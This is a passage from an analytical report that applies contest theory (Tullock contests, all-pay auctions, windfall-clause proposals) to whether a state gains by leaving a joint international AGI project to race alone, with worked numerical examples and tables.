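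Suppose an official expects the state to net 50% of the prize spread and its rival to net 20%. The other 30% must be spending. Both sides spend the same amount, so the difference between their payoffs equals the difference between their chances of winning, and the state must have a 65% chance. That level of spending implies an r of about 0.66, and with that r, a 65% chance of winning requires an a of about 2.6. The official is in effect assuming that the rival pays about 2.6 times as much for each unit of useful research, and the analyst can ask whether that is plausible.

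### When the prizes differ

The rivals may have different amounts at stake. If the leaver's prize spread is D₁ and the rival's is D₂, then under the last-dollar test each side spends in proportion to its own prize. All the formulas still hold if the analyst replaces a with a·D₁/D₂ and measures the leaver's payoff against D₁. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues note in their survey of earlier work that an advantage in strength can offset a rival's greater interest in the prize.

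In the running example with a = 1 and r = 1, suppose the remaining members have twice as much at stake as the leaver, 160 against 80. They spend 35.6 and the leaver spends 17.8. The leaver's chance of winning falls to a third, and the value of leaving falls from 30 to 18.9.

Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, found that when the underdog in a contest comes to value the prize more, both sides spend more. When the favourite comes to value it more, the favourite spends more and the underdog spends less. A leader who announces that AGI is a matter of national survival could therefore provoke a spending race if their state is the underdog, or scare off the weaker rival if it is the favourite.

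This kind of discouragement comes from the ratio form. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, show that in the ratio form, extra effort by the side that is ahead always reduces what the trailing side gains from its next unit of effort. They build a different contest in which the leader's extra effort can increase that gain. Their examples include patent races with weak protection, where the leader's discoveries reach the follower through imitation, reverse engineering and staff who change jobs. If a solo program leaked that much, its lead might encourage the other members to spend more. Tight secrecy on both sides would make the ratio form a safer assumption.

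### Spending that would happen anyway

So far, all of the leaver's spending has counted against leaving. But some of it may be sunk, meaning that the state would spend the money whether or not it left. (Many economists use "sunk" for any money that can't be recovered. A new training run is unrecoverable in that sense, but it still counts against leaving if the state would not have paid for it as a member.)

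If all the spending is sunk, leaving is worth L + D·p, and p replaces u in the exit condition. For equal rivals at r = 1, this doubles the leaver's net gain from the race, from 0.25 to 0.5 of the prize spread. In the example, the value of leaving rises from 30 to 50, which makes leaving the better choice.

More often, only part of the spending is sunk. A state that has sunk less than the equilibrium budget still bears the full cost of any further spending, so it will top up to the same total as before. Its chance of winning does not change, and the value of leaving rises by exactly the sunk amount. An equal leaver at r = 1 spends 20, so it should leave if more than half of that is sunk.

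When spending is sunk, the stronger side always benefits from a more decisive race because it no longer pays more for one. At a = 2 and equal budgets, the stronger side's p rises from 0.59 at r = 0.5 to 0.67 at r = 1 and 0.80 at r = 2, while the weaker side's p falls from 0.41 to 0.33 and then 0.20. The condition on r does not matter because neither side is choosing how much to spend.

But budgets set for other reasons may not be equal. The analyst should then use the actual amounts, which give the leaver odds of (aX/Y)^r. A state with a twofold cost advantage and half its rival's budget has an even chance of winning at any r.

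An analyst can mistakenly count sunk costs on only one side of the comparison. In the earlier example, with r = 0.8, staying was worth 40 and leaving was worth 34, after the state had spent 16. Suppose that 12 of the 16 is for data centres that the state would also build as a member. If the joint project's accounts already include that cost, the 40 is net of it, and the correct comparison is 40 with 34. An analyst who adds the 12 back to the value of leaving gets 46 and wrongly advises the state to leave. If private companies would pay for the data centres outside the project's accounts, and the 40 excludes that cost, 46 is the right figure and the state should leave.

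The rival's sunk spending also affects what leaving is worth. Suppose that a = 1, r = 1 and D = 80, and that the rival's companies will spend 40 on AGI research, twice the equilibrium amount, whatever the leaver does. By Cornes and Hartley's formula for the best reply, the leaver should budget 16.6, which gives it a 29% chance of winning and a u of only 0.09. If the rival's companies would spend 80 or more, the leaver's best budget would be zero.

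### Which AI spending is sunk

Companies have already spent heavily on computing capacity. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have made over $2 trillion in capital investments, though not all for AI, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If the US were deciding whether to leave a joint project, staying would not recover that money.

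Even so, chips used in a race can't be used for anything else. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that divide their computing power between serving customers, research to make AI more capable, and safety research. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a company that raises capability research from 25% to 50% of its computing power takes 18 months, instead of about 22, to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts. If safety research keeps the same share, the company saves those four months by diverting a quarter of its total computing power from serving customers, where it could have earned money.

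The cost of a race therefore includes the income the chips would have earned but excludes their purchase price, which is already spent. If a state takes over chips that cost $100 billion and would have earned their owners $40 billion a year after running costs, a two-year race costs the country $80 billion. An exception is capacity that the state would otherwise have lent to the joint project for nothing. By withdrawing those chips, the state gives up only its share of the project, which the exit condition already includes.

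Future commercial investment is harder to classify. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the large cloud companies' expected spending at about $1.1 trillion in 2027. They would probably build many of those data centres under a joint project too, because customers would still want AI services. But a project along the lines of the 2026 Intelsat plan would stop members' companies from training frontier models without permission. The money for those training runs would therefore be a cost of leaving, even though private companies would pay it. (If the analyst includes the companies' profits in W, their costs have to go in as well.)

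Companies also may not carry out their plans. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq 100 lost $1 trillion in value in October 2026, partly because of fears about spending by five technology companies, which could reach $828 billion for the year. If investors forced the companies to cut back, a government that wanted to keep racing would have to make up the difference, and money that had looked sunk would become a cost of leaving.

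Other costs are easier to classify. A solo program needs electricity, its own researchers, secure buildings, and replacements for any technology the other members supplied. None of these costs is sunk unless the state would have paid it as a member. If leaving means losing access to the members' chips, each unit of research will also cost more, which lowers a.

A leaver may also be able to keep equipment that other members paid for, such as data centres on its own territory. This equipment saves the leaver money and adds nothing to the cost of staying, so its full value to the solo program counts in favour of leaving.

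The US has more reason than most states to treat its spending as sunk, because its companies are building so much for commercial reasons. A smaller state that left to compete with those companies would have to pay for most of its program itself and could do little to influence its rival's spending.

### The odds of winning are not a payoff

Some models of the AI race leave out spending. In Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues' *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for example, two states choose between racing to build superintelligence and pausing. Each state's expected payoff is its chance of winning times the value of winning, plus its chance of losing times the value of losing, with an allowance for catastrophe.

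If there is no risk of catastrophe, their formula reduces to L + D·p. In one of their cases, a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 0.3, so evenly matched states would each expect 0.65. But in a Tullock contest with r = 1, each would also spend 0.175, which the formula leaves out, and so expect 0.475. Leaving out this spending may matter little to their argument about pausing, if both options require about the same amount. It would be a serious mistake in an exit decision, where one option is a share that the state can collect without spending anything more.

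In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) noted that an influential 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman has a related gap because it does not explain why the competitors invest as much as they do. Gan's model includes the trade-off between research and customers but leaves customer income out of the companies' final payoff in order to isolate their reasons for going faster.

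*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) subtracts a fixed investment cost from the payoff of the first side to deploy AGI. This is better than ignoring the cost, but in a contest, what a state has to spend depends on how strong its rival is and how decisive the race is. An analyst who takes the cost from today's budget will therefore underestimate it if both sides would spend more once the race began.

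The size of the error follows from the formula for u, which can also be written as

**u = p·(1 − r·(1 − p)).**

Spending uses up a fraction r·(1 − p) of the value implied by the odds alone. At r = 1, this fraction is the chance of losing, so a state with an 80% chance of winning loses a fifth of that value to spending, and a state with a one-third chance loses two-thirds. Ignoring spending therefore overstates the value of leaving most, in proportional terms, for weak states. In the running example, a state with a = 1/2 and r = 1 would value leaving at 36.7 based on its odds alone, close to the 40 it gets by staying, but leaving is worth only 18.9 after spending.

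## What leaving is worth when the stronger program almost always wins

Once decisiveness, r, is too high for the Tullock solution, at least one side has to randomize its budget so that its rival can't predict it. The easiest case to solve is the all-pay auction, in which the larger effort always wins. Its answer also holds for many races in which luck still matters.

### Why no pair of budgets is stable

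If two equal rivals face a prize spread, D, of 80 and each plans to spend 30, they tie, and each has an even chance of winning. Either side could spend 31 instead and win for certain, which adds 40 to its expected prize for an extra cost of 1. The other would then want to spend 32, and so on up to 80, where winning is no longer worth the money. But a state that expects its rival to spend 80 does best to spend nothing. The rival can then cut its budget to almost nothing, and the bidding starts again.

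Unequal rivals have the same problem. The side that is behind wastes whatever it spends, and the side that is ahead could spend a little less and still win. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side picks its budget at random from a range, with odds such that its rival can't do better by changing its own strategy.

### The equilibrium

Let a be the stronger side's strength relative to its rival's, so that each dollar it spends buys a times as much effort as a dollar its rival spends. The weaker side will never spend more than D. The stronger side can match that effort for D/a, so spending just above D/a guarantees that it wins and leaves it with almost D − D/a. It will not accept less than that, and in equilibrium it gets exactly D − D/a.

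The full solution is:

- The stronger side spends anything between 0 and D/a, with every amount equally likely.
- The weaker side spends nothing with probability 1 − 1/a. Otherwise it spends anything between 0 and D, with every amount equally likely.

To check this, suppose the weaker side spends Y. It beats the stronger side with probability Y/D, so its expected prize is Y. That equals what it spent, so its expected net gain is zero whatever it spends.

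Now suppose the stronger side spends X. It wins if its rival stays out, which has probability 1 − 1/a, or if its rival competes with less effort, which adds X/D. Its expected prize is D·(1 − 1/a) + X. After subtracting X, it keeps D·(1 − 1/a) for every budget in its range. Therefore

**u = 1 − 1/a for the stronger side, and u = 0 for the weaker side.**

In *The all-pay auction with complete information*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) present this solution, which they credit to Hillman and Riley (1989), along with solutions for larger contests. They measure each side's strength as the prize's value to that side divided by its cost per unit of effort. If the two sides have different amounts at stake, the analyst can therefore replace a with a·D₁/D₂, as in a Tullock contest.

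The table uses the running example, in which the loser's payoff is 10, D is 80 and staying is worth 40. The first column now shows the leaver's strength, so values below 1 mean the leaver is weaker.

| Strength ratio (a) | Leaver's chance of winning | Each side's average spending, as a fraction of D | Net contest payoff (u) | Value of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 70 |
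| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 10 |
| 1/4 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 10 |

The side that makes the larger effort always wins here, but the stronger side can still lose because it sometimes picks a low budget. At a = 2, it loses a quarter of the time.

Equal rivals waste the entire prize, D, on average, with the winner spending two-thirds of it and the loser one-third. In the example, even the winner ends up with 90 − 53.3 = 36.7 on average, less than the 40 it would have received by staying.

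A weaker state should leave only if L > s·J, meaning that coming second in a race is worth more to it than its share of the joint project. Its chance of winning does not affect this condition, because its spending on the race cancels the expected gain from winning.

### What random budgets mean for a government

Governments don't set budgets at random, so a more natural reading of the randomness is that the rival cannot predict the budget, perhaps because the state keeps its largest training runs secret or because its legislature is unpredictable.

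If the stronger side can publicly commit to a budget before its rival chooses, it can set one just above D/a and drive the weaker side out. Its payoff is still 1 − 1/a, but is now certain. If the weaker side has to commit first, it will spend nothing, since the stronger side would outspend it, and the stronger side keeps nearly the whole prize. So 1 − 1/a is a fairly cautious estimate of the stronger side's payoff, as long as both sides know which of them is stronger.

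That last condition matters because the payoff is very sensitive to a when the rivals are close in strength. Raising a from 1 to 1.1 adds 7.3 to the value of leaving in the example, compared with about 2 in a Tullock contest with r = 1. Suppose a state thinks it is equally likely to be twice as strong as its rival or half as strong, and both sides will learn the truth before they set their budgets. Leaving is then worth 50 if the state is stronger and 10 if it is weaker, an average of 30. An analyst who used the middle value, a = 1, would value leaving at 10.

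### When costs are not proportional to effort

The argument about matching the weaker side's maximum effort also works when costs are more complicated. *Constructing Equilibria in All-Pay Contests with Applications to Competitions with Conditional Investments* (Siegel 2008) defines a contestant's reach as the highest effort at which winning would still be worth the cost. In a two-sided race, the side with the higher reach nets what it would keep if it won with effort equal to its rival's reach, and the other side nets nothing.

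Suppose the rival pays 1 for each unit of effort, so its reach is 80. The leaver pays 0.5 for each of its first 40 units, then 1.25 for each further unit because it runs short of electricity. At a small scale the leaver looks twice as strong as its rival, which would imply a net gain of 40 from the race. But matching the rival's reach would cost it 20 + 50 = 70, so it nets only 10. An analyst who estimates a from today's budgets could easily predict the larger gain, because the relevant costs are those of a program at full scale.

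Sunk spending also extends a state's reach. If two rivals are equally efficient and only the leaver has sunk spending, of 16, the leaver needs 64 of new money to match its rival's reach. It nets 16, and leaving is worth 26 instead of 10.

A leaver with half its rival's strength gets no such benefit at first. With 80 of new money, it can produce only 40 units of effort, against the rival's 80, so its sunk spending adds nothing to the value of leaving until that spending exceeds 80. In a Tullock contest with r = 1, every sunk dollar up to the equilibrium budget counts in full toward the value of leaving, even for a weak state. A government that justifies leaving by pointing to data centers it has already paid for is therefore assuming that the stronger program doesn't win too reliably.

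### More than one rival

Baye and colleagues report that when three or more rivals differ in strength, only the two strongest spend anything. If several weaker rivals are equally strong, there are many equilibria, which differ in how many of those rivals take part and in total spending. The strongest side gets the same payoff in every equilibrium.

A leaver that is twice as strong as its nearest competitor therefore nets half the prize spread, whether it faces one such competitor or five. By contrast, in a Tullock contest with r = 1, adding a third equal contestant cuts everyone's payoff by more than half. When a race is very decisive, an analyst can ignore all but the strongest rival.

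### Less extreme races with the same payoffs

The all-pay auction's payoffs apply to any two-sided Tullock contest in which r is at least 2, so the model can be useful even though few people would expect one extra chip to settle an AGI race. *Rent seeking and rent dissipation* (Alcalde and Dahm, 2010) proved that an equilibrium with these payoffs exists for a class of contests defined partly by how strongly effort affects the chance of winning. *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players* (Sahm, 2022) reports that when r is above 2, every equilibrium has the same average efforts, chances of winning and payoffs as the all-pay auction.

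When r is finite and above 2, the sides choose among separate budget levels instead of a continuous range. This does not affect the exit condition, which depends only on the average payoff.

With r = 2, a side that makes 60% of the total effort wins only 69% of the time, yet the stronger side still nets 1 − 1/a. An analyst who is confident that r is at least 2 doesn't need a more precise estimate. The analyst only needs to ask well-informed people whether a side with 1.5 times its rival's effort would have odds of winning of at least 2.25 to 1.

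Also, u has a single value only if the equilibrium payoff is unique. Ewerhart proved in *Revenue ranking of optimally biased contests* (2017) that a Tullock contest between two unequal rivals has a unique equilibrium when r is 2 or less. *On the uniqueness of the mixed equilibrium in the Tullock contest* (Ewerhart, 2024) proves that the two-player contest has exactly one equilibrium in randomized strategies.

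The difference form, in which the odds depend on the gap between the two efforts, behaves similarly once luck plays a small enough part. *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* finds that as such a contest becomes more decisive, at least two contestants bid up to what the prize is worth to the second-ranked contestant, and any others eventually drop out.

### Races of intermediate decisiveness

When rivals are unequal, fixed budgets stop being stable before r reaches 2. The highest r at which they are stable is 1.38 when a = 2 and 1.19 when a = 4. Wang (2010), in *The Optimal Accuracy Level in Asymmetric Contests*, worked out an equilibrium for values of r between that limit and 2. The stronger side has a fixed budget, and the weaker side sometimes stays out and sometimes competes with a fixed budget of its own.

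The stronger side's payoff follows from four steps:

1. The weaker side must be indifferent between competing and staying out. When it competes, its spending, Y, therefore equals its expected prize. If q is its chance of winning when it competes, then Y = q·D.
2. It must also pass the last-dollar test from the Tullock solution, which requires Y = r·q·(1 − q)·D. Both equations hold only if 1 − q = 1/r. So when the weaker side competes, the stronger side wins with probability 1/r, and Y = D·(r − 1)/r.
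3. Those odds determine how much effort the stronger side must be making. Dividing by a converts that effort into money: X = D·(r − 1)^((r−1)/r) / (a·r).
4. The stronger side must pass its own last-dollar test. It does so when the expected value of the prize it loses to its rival equals its own spending, X. It therefore keeps D − 2X.

Dividing by D gives

**u = 1 − 2(r − 1)^((r−1)/r) / (a·r).**

The weaker side nets zero throughout this range.

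Suppose a = 2, r = 1.5 and D = 80. The stronger side spends 21.2. The weaker side competes 79% of the time, spending 26.7 for a one-third chance of winning, and otherwise spends nothing. The stronger side wins 74% of the time overall and has a u of 0.47, so leaving is worth 47.7.

The formula agrees with the other two solutions at the ends of its range. When r = 2, the term (r − 1)^((r−1)/r) equals 1, and u becomes 1 − 1/a. At the lower end, r = 1 + a^(−r), and the formula reduces to u = 2/r − 1. The Tullock solution gives the same value there, because the stronger side's chance of winning is 1/r. With a = 2, both formulas give 0.446.

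Spending falls as r rises through this range, because the weaker side stays out more often. Sahm shows that total spending is highest at the lower end of the range if the weaker side has at least 28% of the stronger side's strength. If the pair is more unequal, total spending peaks at a lower r, where both budgets are still fixed. At a = 2, it peaks at r = 1.38, where the two sides together spend 55% of the prize spread, compared with 50% in an all-pay auction.

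### Is a more decisive race more tempting?

The next table brings the three solutions together. It shows u for the leaver.

| Strength ratio (a) | r near 0 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |

When r is near 0, neither side has a reason to spend much, so each nets about half the prize spread. As r rises to 2, a state with four times its rival's strength keeps gaining, while equal and weaker states lose.

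At a = 2, the payoff under the Tullock solution dips only temporarily. Once r passes 1.38, the weaker side sometimes stays out and the stronger side can win more often while spending less, so its payoff rises back to 0.50 at r = 2. A state needs more than twice its rival's strength to prefer a highly decisive race to a coin toss, because 1 − 1/a exceeds one half only when a is above 2.

The leading program's near-certain win is a reason to leave only for a state that already has a substantial advantage and can expect to keep it after leaving. For two equal rivals it is a reason to stay, because each could leave to try to take the lead, and if both do, they spend as much on the contest as the prize is worth.

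In the running example, at r = 1 a state gains by leaving only if it is more than about 1.58 times as strong as its rival. This threshold rises to about 1.72 when r is near 1.45, then falls to 1.6 for r of 2 or more. So for any r of at least 1, the analyst can advise a state to stay if its strength ratio is below 1.58 and to leave if it is above 1.72. These thresholds depend on the example's payoffs, but they show that a good estimate of relative strength can be more useful than a good estimate of r.

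### An early application to AGI

Economists had applied an all-pay model to the AGI race by 2020. In its basic version, two teams each decide how much to invest in research. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, and the loser does not get its investment back. Each team decides whether to enter based on its technology, its costs and how much it expects its rival to invest.

The main result was that only the most competitive teams take part. Because AGI is so difficult to build, the modelers concluded that the number of serious competitors would probably never be large. They also found that a second prize for an intermediate result would attract more competitors and make AGI more likely.

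They worried that a race would lead teams to neglect safety, and they recommended taxing AI and using public procurement to reduce that danger. A tax would make winning less valuable. Procurement, in which governments commission the technology, would help coordinate the teams and encourage them to cooperate.

The tax is harder to apply to a state that leaves a joint project, because no higher authority can collect it. The remaining members could get a similar effect by refusing to trade with the leaver. In an all-pay race with a = 2, if such a ban reduced the winner's payoff from 90 to 70 and left the loser's unchanged, the value of leaving would fall from 50 to 40, the same as the value of staying. Public procurement is more like the joint project itself, since governments would be paying for AGI and setting the terms.

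In this model, each team's technology sets a ceiling on its chance of success, and a team with a smaller budget than its rival can still win. "All-pay" here means only that losers pay too, not that the larger investment wins. The model builds on the 2016 one by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which the team with the highest score is certain to win. Teams in that earlier model can raise their scores only by taking fewer safety precautions, not by spending more.

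### What certain victory leaves out

An all-pay auction always has a winner, but a real race could end with nobody building AGI. Suppose there is a 75% chance that AGI is achievable, and that a failed race leaves a state with the loser's payoff. The prize spread is then effectively 60 instead of 80, and leaving is worth 40 at a = 2, down from 50. But the joint project will also fail if AGI is not achievable, so applying the 75% to the race and not to J will make staying look better than it is.

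The assumption also rules out lucky breakthroughs by a program with fewer resources. This matters most for weak states. If r is 1, leaving is worth 18.9 to a state with half its rival's strength, but the all-pay auction gives a value of 10. If the state's share of the joint project were worth 15, it would gain by leaving when r is 1 but lose by leaving under the all-pay auction, so the analyst would need evidence about r after all.

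## How the gap between winning and losing changes the answer

In a contest, a wider gap between the value of winning and the value of losing makes leaving more attractive only for a state that is much stronger than its rival. For most other states, it makes leaving worse.

To see the effect of the gap alone, hold the sum of the two payoffs, W + L, at a fixed total, T. Then L = (T − D)/2, and the payoff from leaving, L + D·u, becomes

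**T/2 + D·(u − 1/2).**

A wider prize spread, D, therefore helps only a state whose net contest payoff, u, is above one half. With T = 100 and r = 1, the model gives these values of leaving:

| Strength ratio (a) | D = 100 (100 or 0) | D = 60 (80 or 20) | D = 20 (60 or 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 58 | 53 |
| 2 | 44 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 | 25 | 35 | 45 |
| 1/2 | 11 | 27 | 42 |

The state with a = 2 wins two races out of three, yet it would still prefer the smallest gap. A wider gap raises its expected prize, but it also raises both sides' budgets, and the state's own extra spending exceeds the rise in its expected prize.

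In the running example, W = 90, L = 10 and the state's share is worth 40. If the total stays at 100 and a = r = 1, leaving is worth 50 − D/4, where D = W − L, so the state should leave only if D is below 40. If the winner got 70 and the loser 30, the state would be indifferent. With a larger gap, such as the running example's 80, it should stay.

### How strong a state has to be

In the Tullock solution, the cutoff comes from setting u to one half. Write A for a^r, so that the chance of winning is p = A/(1 + A). Then

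p − r·p·(1 − p) = 1/2

simplifies to A² − 2rA − 1 = 0. Its positive root is A = r + √(1 + r²), so the strength ratio at which a wider gap starts to help is

**a\* = (r + √(1 + r²))^(1/r).**

This formula applies for r up to 4/3, where the weaker side starts to stay out some of the time. Between r = 4/3 and r = 2, the solution for intermediate races gives a\* = 4(r − 1)^((r−1)/r)/r. For r of 2 or more, the stronger side's u is 1 − 1/a, so a\* is 2.

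| Decisiveness (r) | Cutoff (a\*) | Chance of winning at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 2.72 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2.62 | 62% |
| 1 | 2.41 | 71% |
| 4/3 | 2.28 | 75% |
| 2 or more | 2.00 | 75% |

The cutoff varies little with r, which helps because r is hard to estimate. At any r, a wider gap between winning and losing hurts a state with less than twice its rival's strength and benefits a state with more than 2.72 times its rival's strength.

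A state that would spend all the money anyway has a lower threshold to meet. Its chance of winning replaces u, so a wider gap between winning and losing favors leaving if the state is more likely than not to win. An American official and a British one could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the size of the same prize is a reason to leave.

The calculation relies on u staying the same as D changes. Kuang and Lu (2026) prove a similar result in *Equilibrium Architecture in Multi-Battle Contests with Count-Dependent Prizes* for a contest on several identical fronts, with r at most 1 on each. The two sides may have different costs, and they divide a fixed prize according to how many fronts each wins. What a side gets for losing every front does not affect incentives, and effort is proportional to the rest of the prize.

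In a model of a contest on several fronts, how the prize is divided matters as well as its size. If each front carries an equal part of the prize, equal rivals with r = 1 each spend a quarter of the total, as in a single race. Suppose instead that the side that wins most of seven fronts takes everything. If each side spent until another dollar would add only a dollar to its expected winnings, it would spend 35/64 of the prize. That is more than the half it can expect to win, so fixed budgets are no longer stable. An AGI race that rewarded leads in chips and in models separately would be much cheaper than one with a single overall winner.

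### Raising or lowering the loser's payoff alone

In practice, W and L need not move in opposite directions. A treaty might protect the loser's territory at no cost to the winner, for example. For this purpose it helps to write the payoff from leaving as

**u·W + (1 − u)·L.**

So if u stays the same, each extra unit of L adds 1 − u to the value of leaving, and this increase is larger for states that are more likely to lose. At r = 1, it is 0.75 for a state with an equal rival and 0.36 for one with a = 4.

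Suppose W stays at 90 and L rises from 10 to 30 for both sides. The gap shrinks from 80 to 60, and each side spends 15 on the race instead of 20. For equal rivals, the value of leaving rises from 30 to 45. This is more than the share of 40 each gets by staying, so both states now have a reason to leave.

If L rises only for the leaver, the gain is smaller. The leaver has 60 at stake and its rival has 80, so the leaver's effective strength ratio is 0.75. Its chance of winning falls to 43%, and leaving is worth 41 instead of 45.

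*AGI and World Government*, a note on Forethought's site, argues that the first project to build AGI could in effect become a world government, and that countries outside it should therefore receive major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty. If those reassurances also cover a member that left, raced and lost, they raise L and make leaving more attractive. Forethought's 2026 plan avoids this because a member that left to race would lose its good standing and the benefits that come with it. A project could still promise every country protection from conquest, but it should expect that promise to make members somewhat more willing to leave.

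### When losing is worse than today

In the running example, the loser still gets 10. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* instead treats the second state's payoff as roughly zero, on the grounds that the first state to build AGI would dominate it militarily, politically and economically. If zero means today's position, losing independence would be much worse than zero.

Suppose W is still 90 but L is −50. At a = 1 and r = 1, leaving is worth −15. Even a state with a = 4, which wins 80% of the time, can expect only 39.6 from leaving, slightly less than the 40 it gets by staying. With L at 10, leaving would be worth 61 to it.

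Fear of losing also makes both sides spend more on the race. Equal rivals each spend 35 when D is 140, compared with 20 when D is 80, and their odds stay even. If only the leaver has so much to lose, with L at −50 for the leaver and 10 for its rival, it spends more than its rival and has a 64% chance of winning at r = 1. But leaving is still worth only about 7.

Some governments could not afford the spending these formulas imply. Suppose two equal rivals at r = 1 can each spend at most 30. They reach that limit when the gap D is 120, and a larger gap does not raise their spending. At or above that gap, leaving is worth the average of W and L, minus 30.

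An analyst who uses a very low L should say who would inflict the loss. If the danger is that the other members would punish a state for leaving, staying avoids it. If the danger is domination by a country outside the project, a state that stays faces it too, because the joint project could lose to that country. The analyst should then lower J as well as L, because lowering only L makes staying look safer than it is.

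Some writers doubt that the gap is so large. Dung (2025) argues in *Against racing to AGI* that it is not obvious the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage over the losers.

### Governments that dislike risk

A risk-averse government would accept less than the average payoff in exchange for certainty. Suppose a government values an even chance of 90 or 10 at a certain 40, rather than the average of 50, and its dislike of risk doesn't depend on how rich it is. If two equal rivals both have these preferences and r is 1, each spends 18.4 instead of 20, and leaving is worth 21.6 instead of 30. Each saves 1.6 on spending, which is much less than the 10 it loses because of the risk.

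A narrower gap removes most of this penalty. If the winner gets 60 and the loser 40, the same dislike of risk lowers the value of leaving only from 45 to 44.4. The penalty is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so cutting the gap to a quarter reduces the penalty to about a sixteenth.

When the rivals are unequal, the result depends on which of them is cautious. At a = 2 and r = 1, leaving is worth 46 to a government that doesn't mind risk. If only the leaver is cautious, the value falls to 36, and the government should stay. If both are equally cautious, the value is again 46, because the weaker rival cuts its budget more than the leaver does, and the leaver's chance of winning rises from 67% to 77%. Caution on both sides therefore may not keep a strong state in the project.

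These figures assume that the loser is worse off by the full amount it spent on the contest. Gan cites a 1995 result by Skaperdas and Gan that a given attitude to risk can raise or lower a contestant's effort and its odds of winning, depending on the loser's liability for what it spent. If a government's leaders would lose power after a defeat no matter how much they had spent, fear of losing might lead them to spend more.

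Risk aversion can also be counted twice. Marking down very large prizes because an extra trillion dollars matters less to a rich country already accounts for some of it. A share of the joint project is also risky, since the project's value could turn out to be much higher or lower than J, so the same government should discount that share too.

### Promising to share the prize

Rivals could narrow the gap themselves by agreeing that whoever wins will share. The best-known such proposal is the windfall clause. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which an AI company commits in advance to donate part of its profits if they ever become extremely large, for instance above 1% of world economic output. The donated share rises with profits, up to half of each extra dollar. Since such profits are unlikely, signing costs a company little in expectation.

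That proposal was mainly meant to spread wealth. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) studied how it would affect a race in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. They added it to the 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which companies compete by skipping safety work. A safe win is worth 1 and a disaster 0. A company that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − e, so e is the prize spread.

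Suppose e is 0.5 and the winner pledges half its prize to causes that every company values at 80% of keeping the money. The winner's payoff falls to 0.9 and the loser's rises to 0.65, so the gap halves to 0.25. In general, pledging a fraction τ of the prize shrinks the gap by that fraction.

Losing is now less bad, so the leader takes more care. If its capability lead is 0.25, its chance of avoiding disaster rises from 50% to 90%. Its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.81, and the loser's from 0.25 to about 0.59.

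In a typical two-company case, Bova and colleagues found that both companies would gain by pledging the entire windfall, as long as they valued donated money at least 60% as much as money they kept. Companies were more willing to sign the pledge when the race was more dangerous.

This result depends on the danger. A leader that would have been fully safe anyway can only lose by signing the clause. The same is true of a strong state in a contest without catastrophe. In the running example at r = 1, requiring the winner to hand 20 to the loser cuts D from 80 to 40. This raises the value of racing from 30 to 40 for equal rivals but lowers it from 61 to 56 for a state with a = 4. A state stronger than a\* would refuse to sign, so the agreement is hardest to get when one side is far ahead.

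Equal rivals would also get 40 from the joint project, so a good enough agreement to share the prize of a race could remove their reason for being in the project.

More recent models also find that sharing slows a race. In Gan's model of three AI companies, each company keeps some value whoever wins, and the winner gets a prize on top. In the baseline, the winner gets two-thirds of the total and the others get a sixth each. Giving the winner half and the others a quarter each would halve the prize. By the model's formulas, companies would then put 8% of their computing power into capability research instead of 50%, and the final stretch to AI that outperforms the best human experts would take 29 months instead of 18. They slow down because they share a risk of catastrophe, which the exit condition does not yet include. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calculates how much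 sharing would stop rivals from deploying AGI too early.

Who controls the shared money also matters. Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, argues that if a company's managers could direct the donations, they would be the main beneficiaries and would have more reason to race. A fund controlled by the winning state would have a similar problem. The losing state would place little value on it, so the gap would hardly shrink.

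### Would the winner pay?

The most serious objection to all such promises is that the winner may be too powerful for anyone to enforce them. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged that a company with windfall profits would be among the most powerful actors in the world and could bribe or threaten lawmakers and judges. In a 2020 critique later posted as *Jan Leike on the windfall clause*, the AI researcher Jan Leike pointed out that a company making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for one year.

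Bova and colleagues found that companies would rarely want to abandon the clause once they learned who was ahead. But this result applies to a race still under way, when a leader that withdrew would give up the safety that the clause brings. After a safe victory, the winner has already had that benefit and is left only with the payment it owes under the clause.

Lawyers can strengthen a clause between companies. In a 2022 reply to Jan Leike's post, O'Keefe recommended naming one or a few recipients, who would then have a strong reason to sue. *The windfall clause has a remedies problem* suggests that the main remedy should be a court order to perform the contract, since a court might find the lost donations too speculative to award damages. Neither change helps much against a state, because no court can force it to pay.

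Another approach is to give the losers property before the race is over. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested ownership stakes for the clause's recipients. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes the publicly traded AGI company described earlier, which would sell shares abroad and try to reduce the risk of expropriation. A shareholder doesn't depend on a future donation, but the host government could still seize the company, so the protection depends on how strong that government's reasons are for respecting foreign property.

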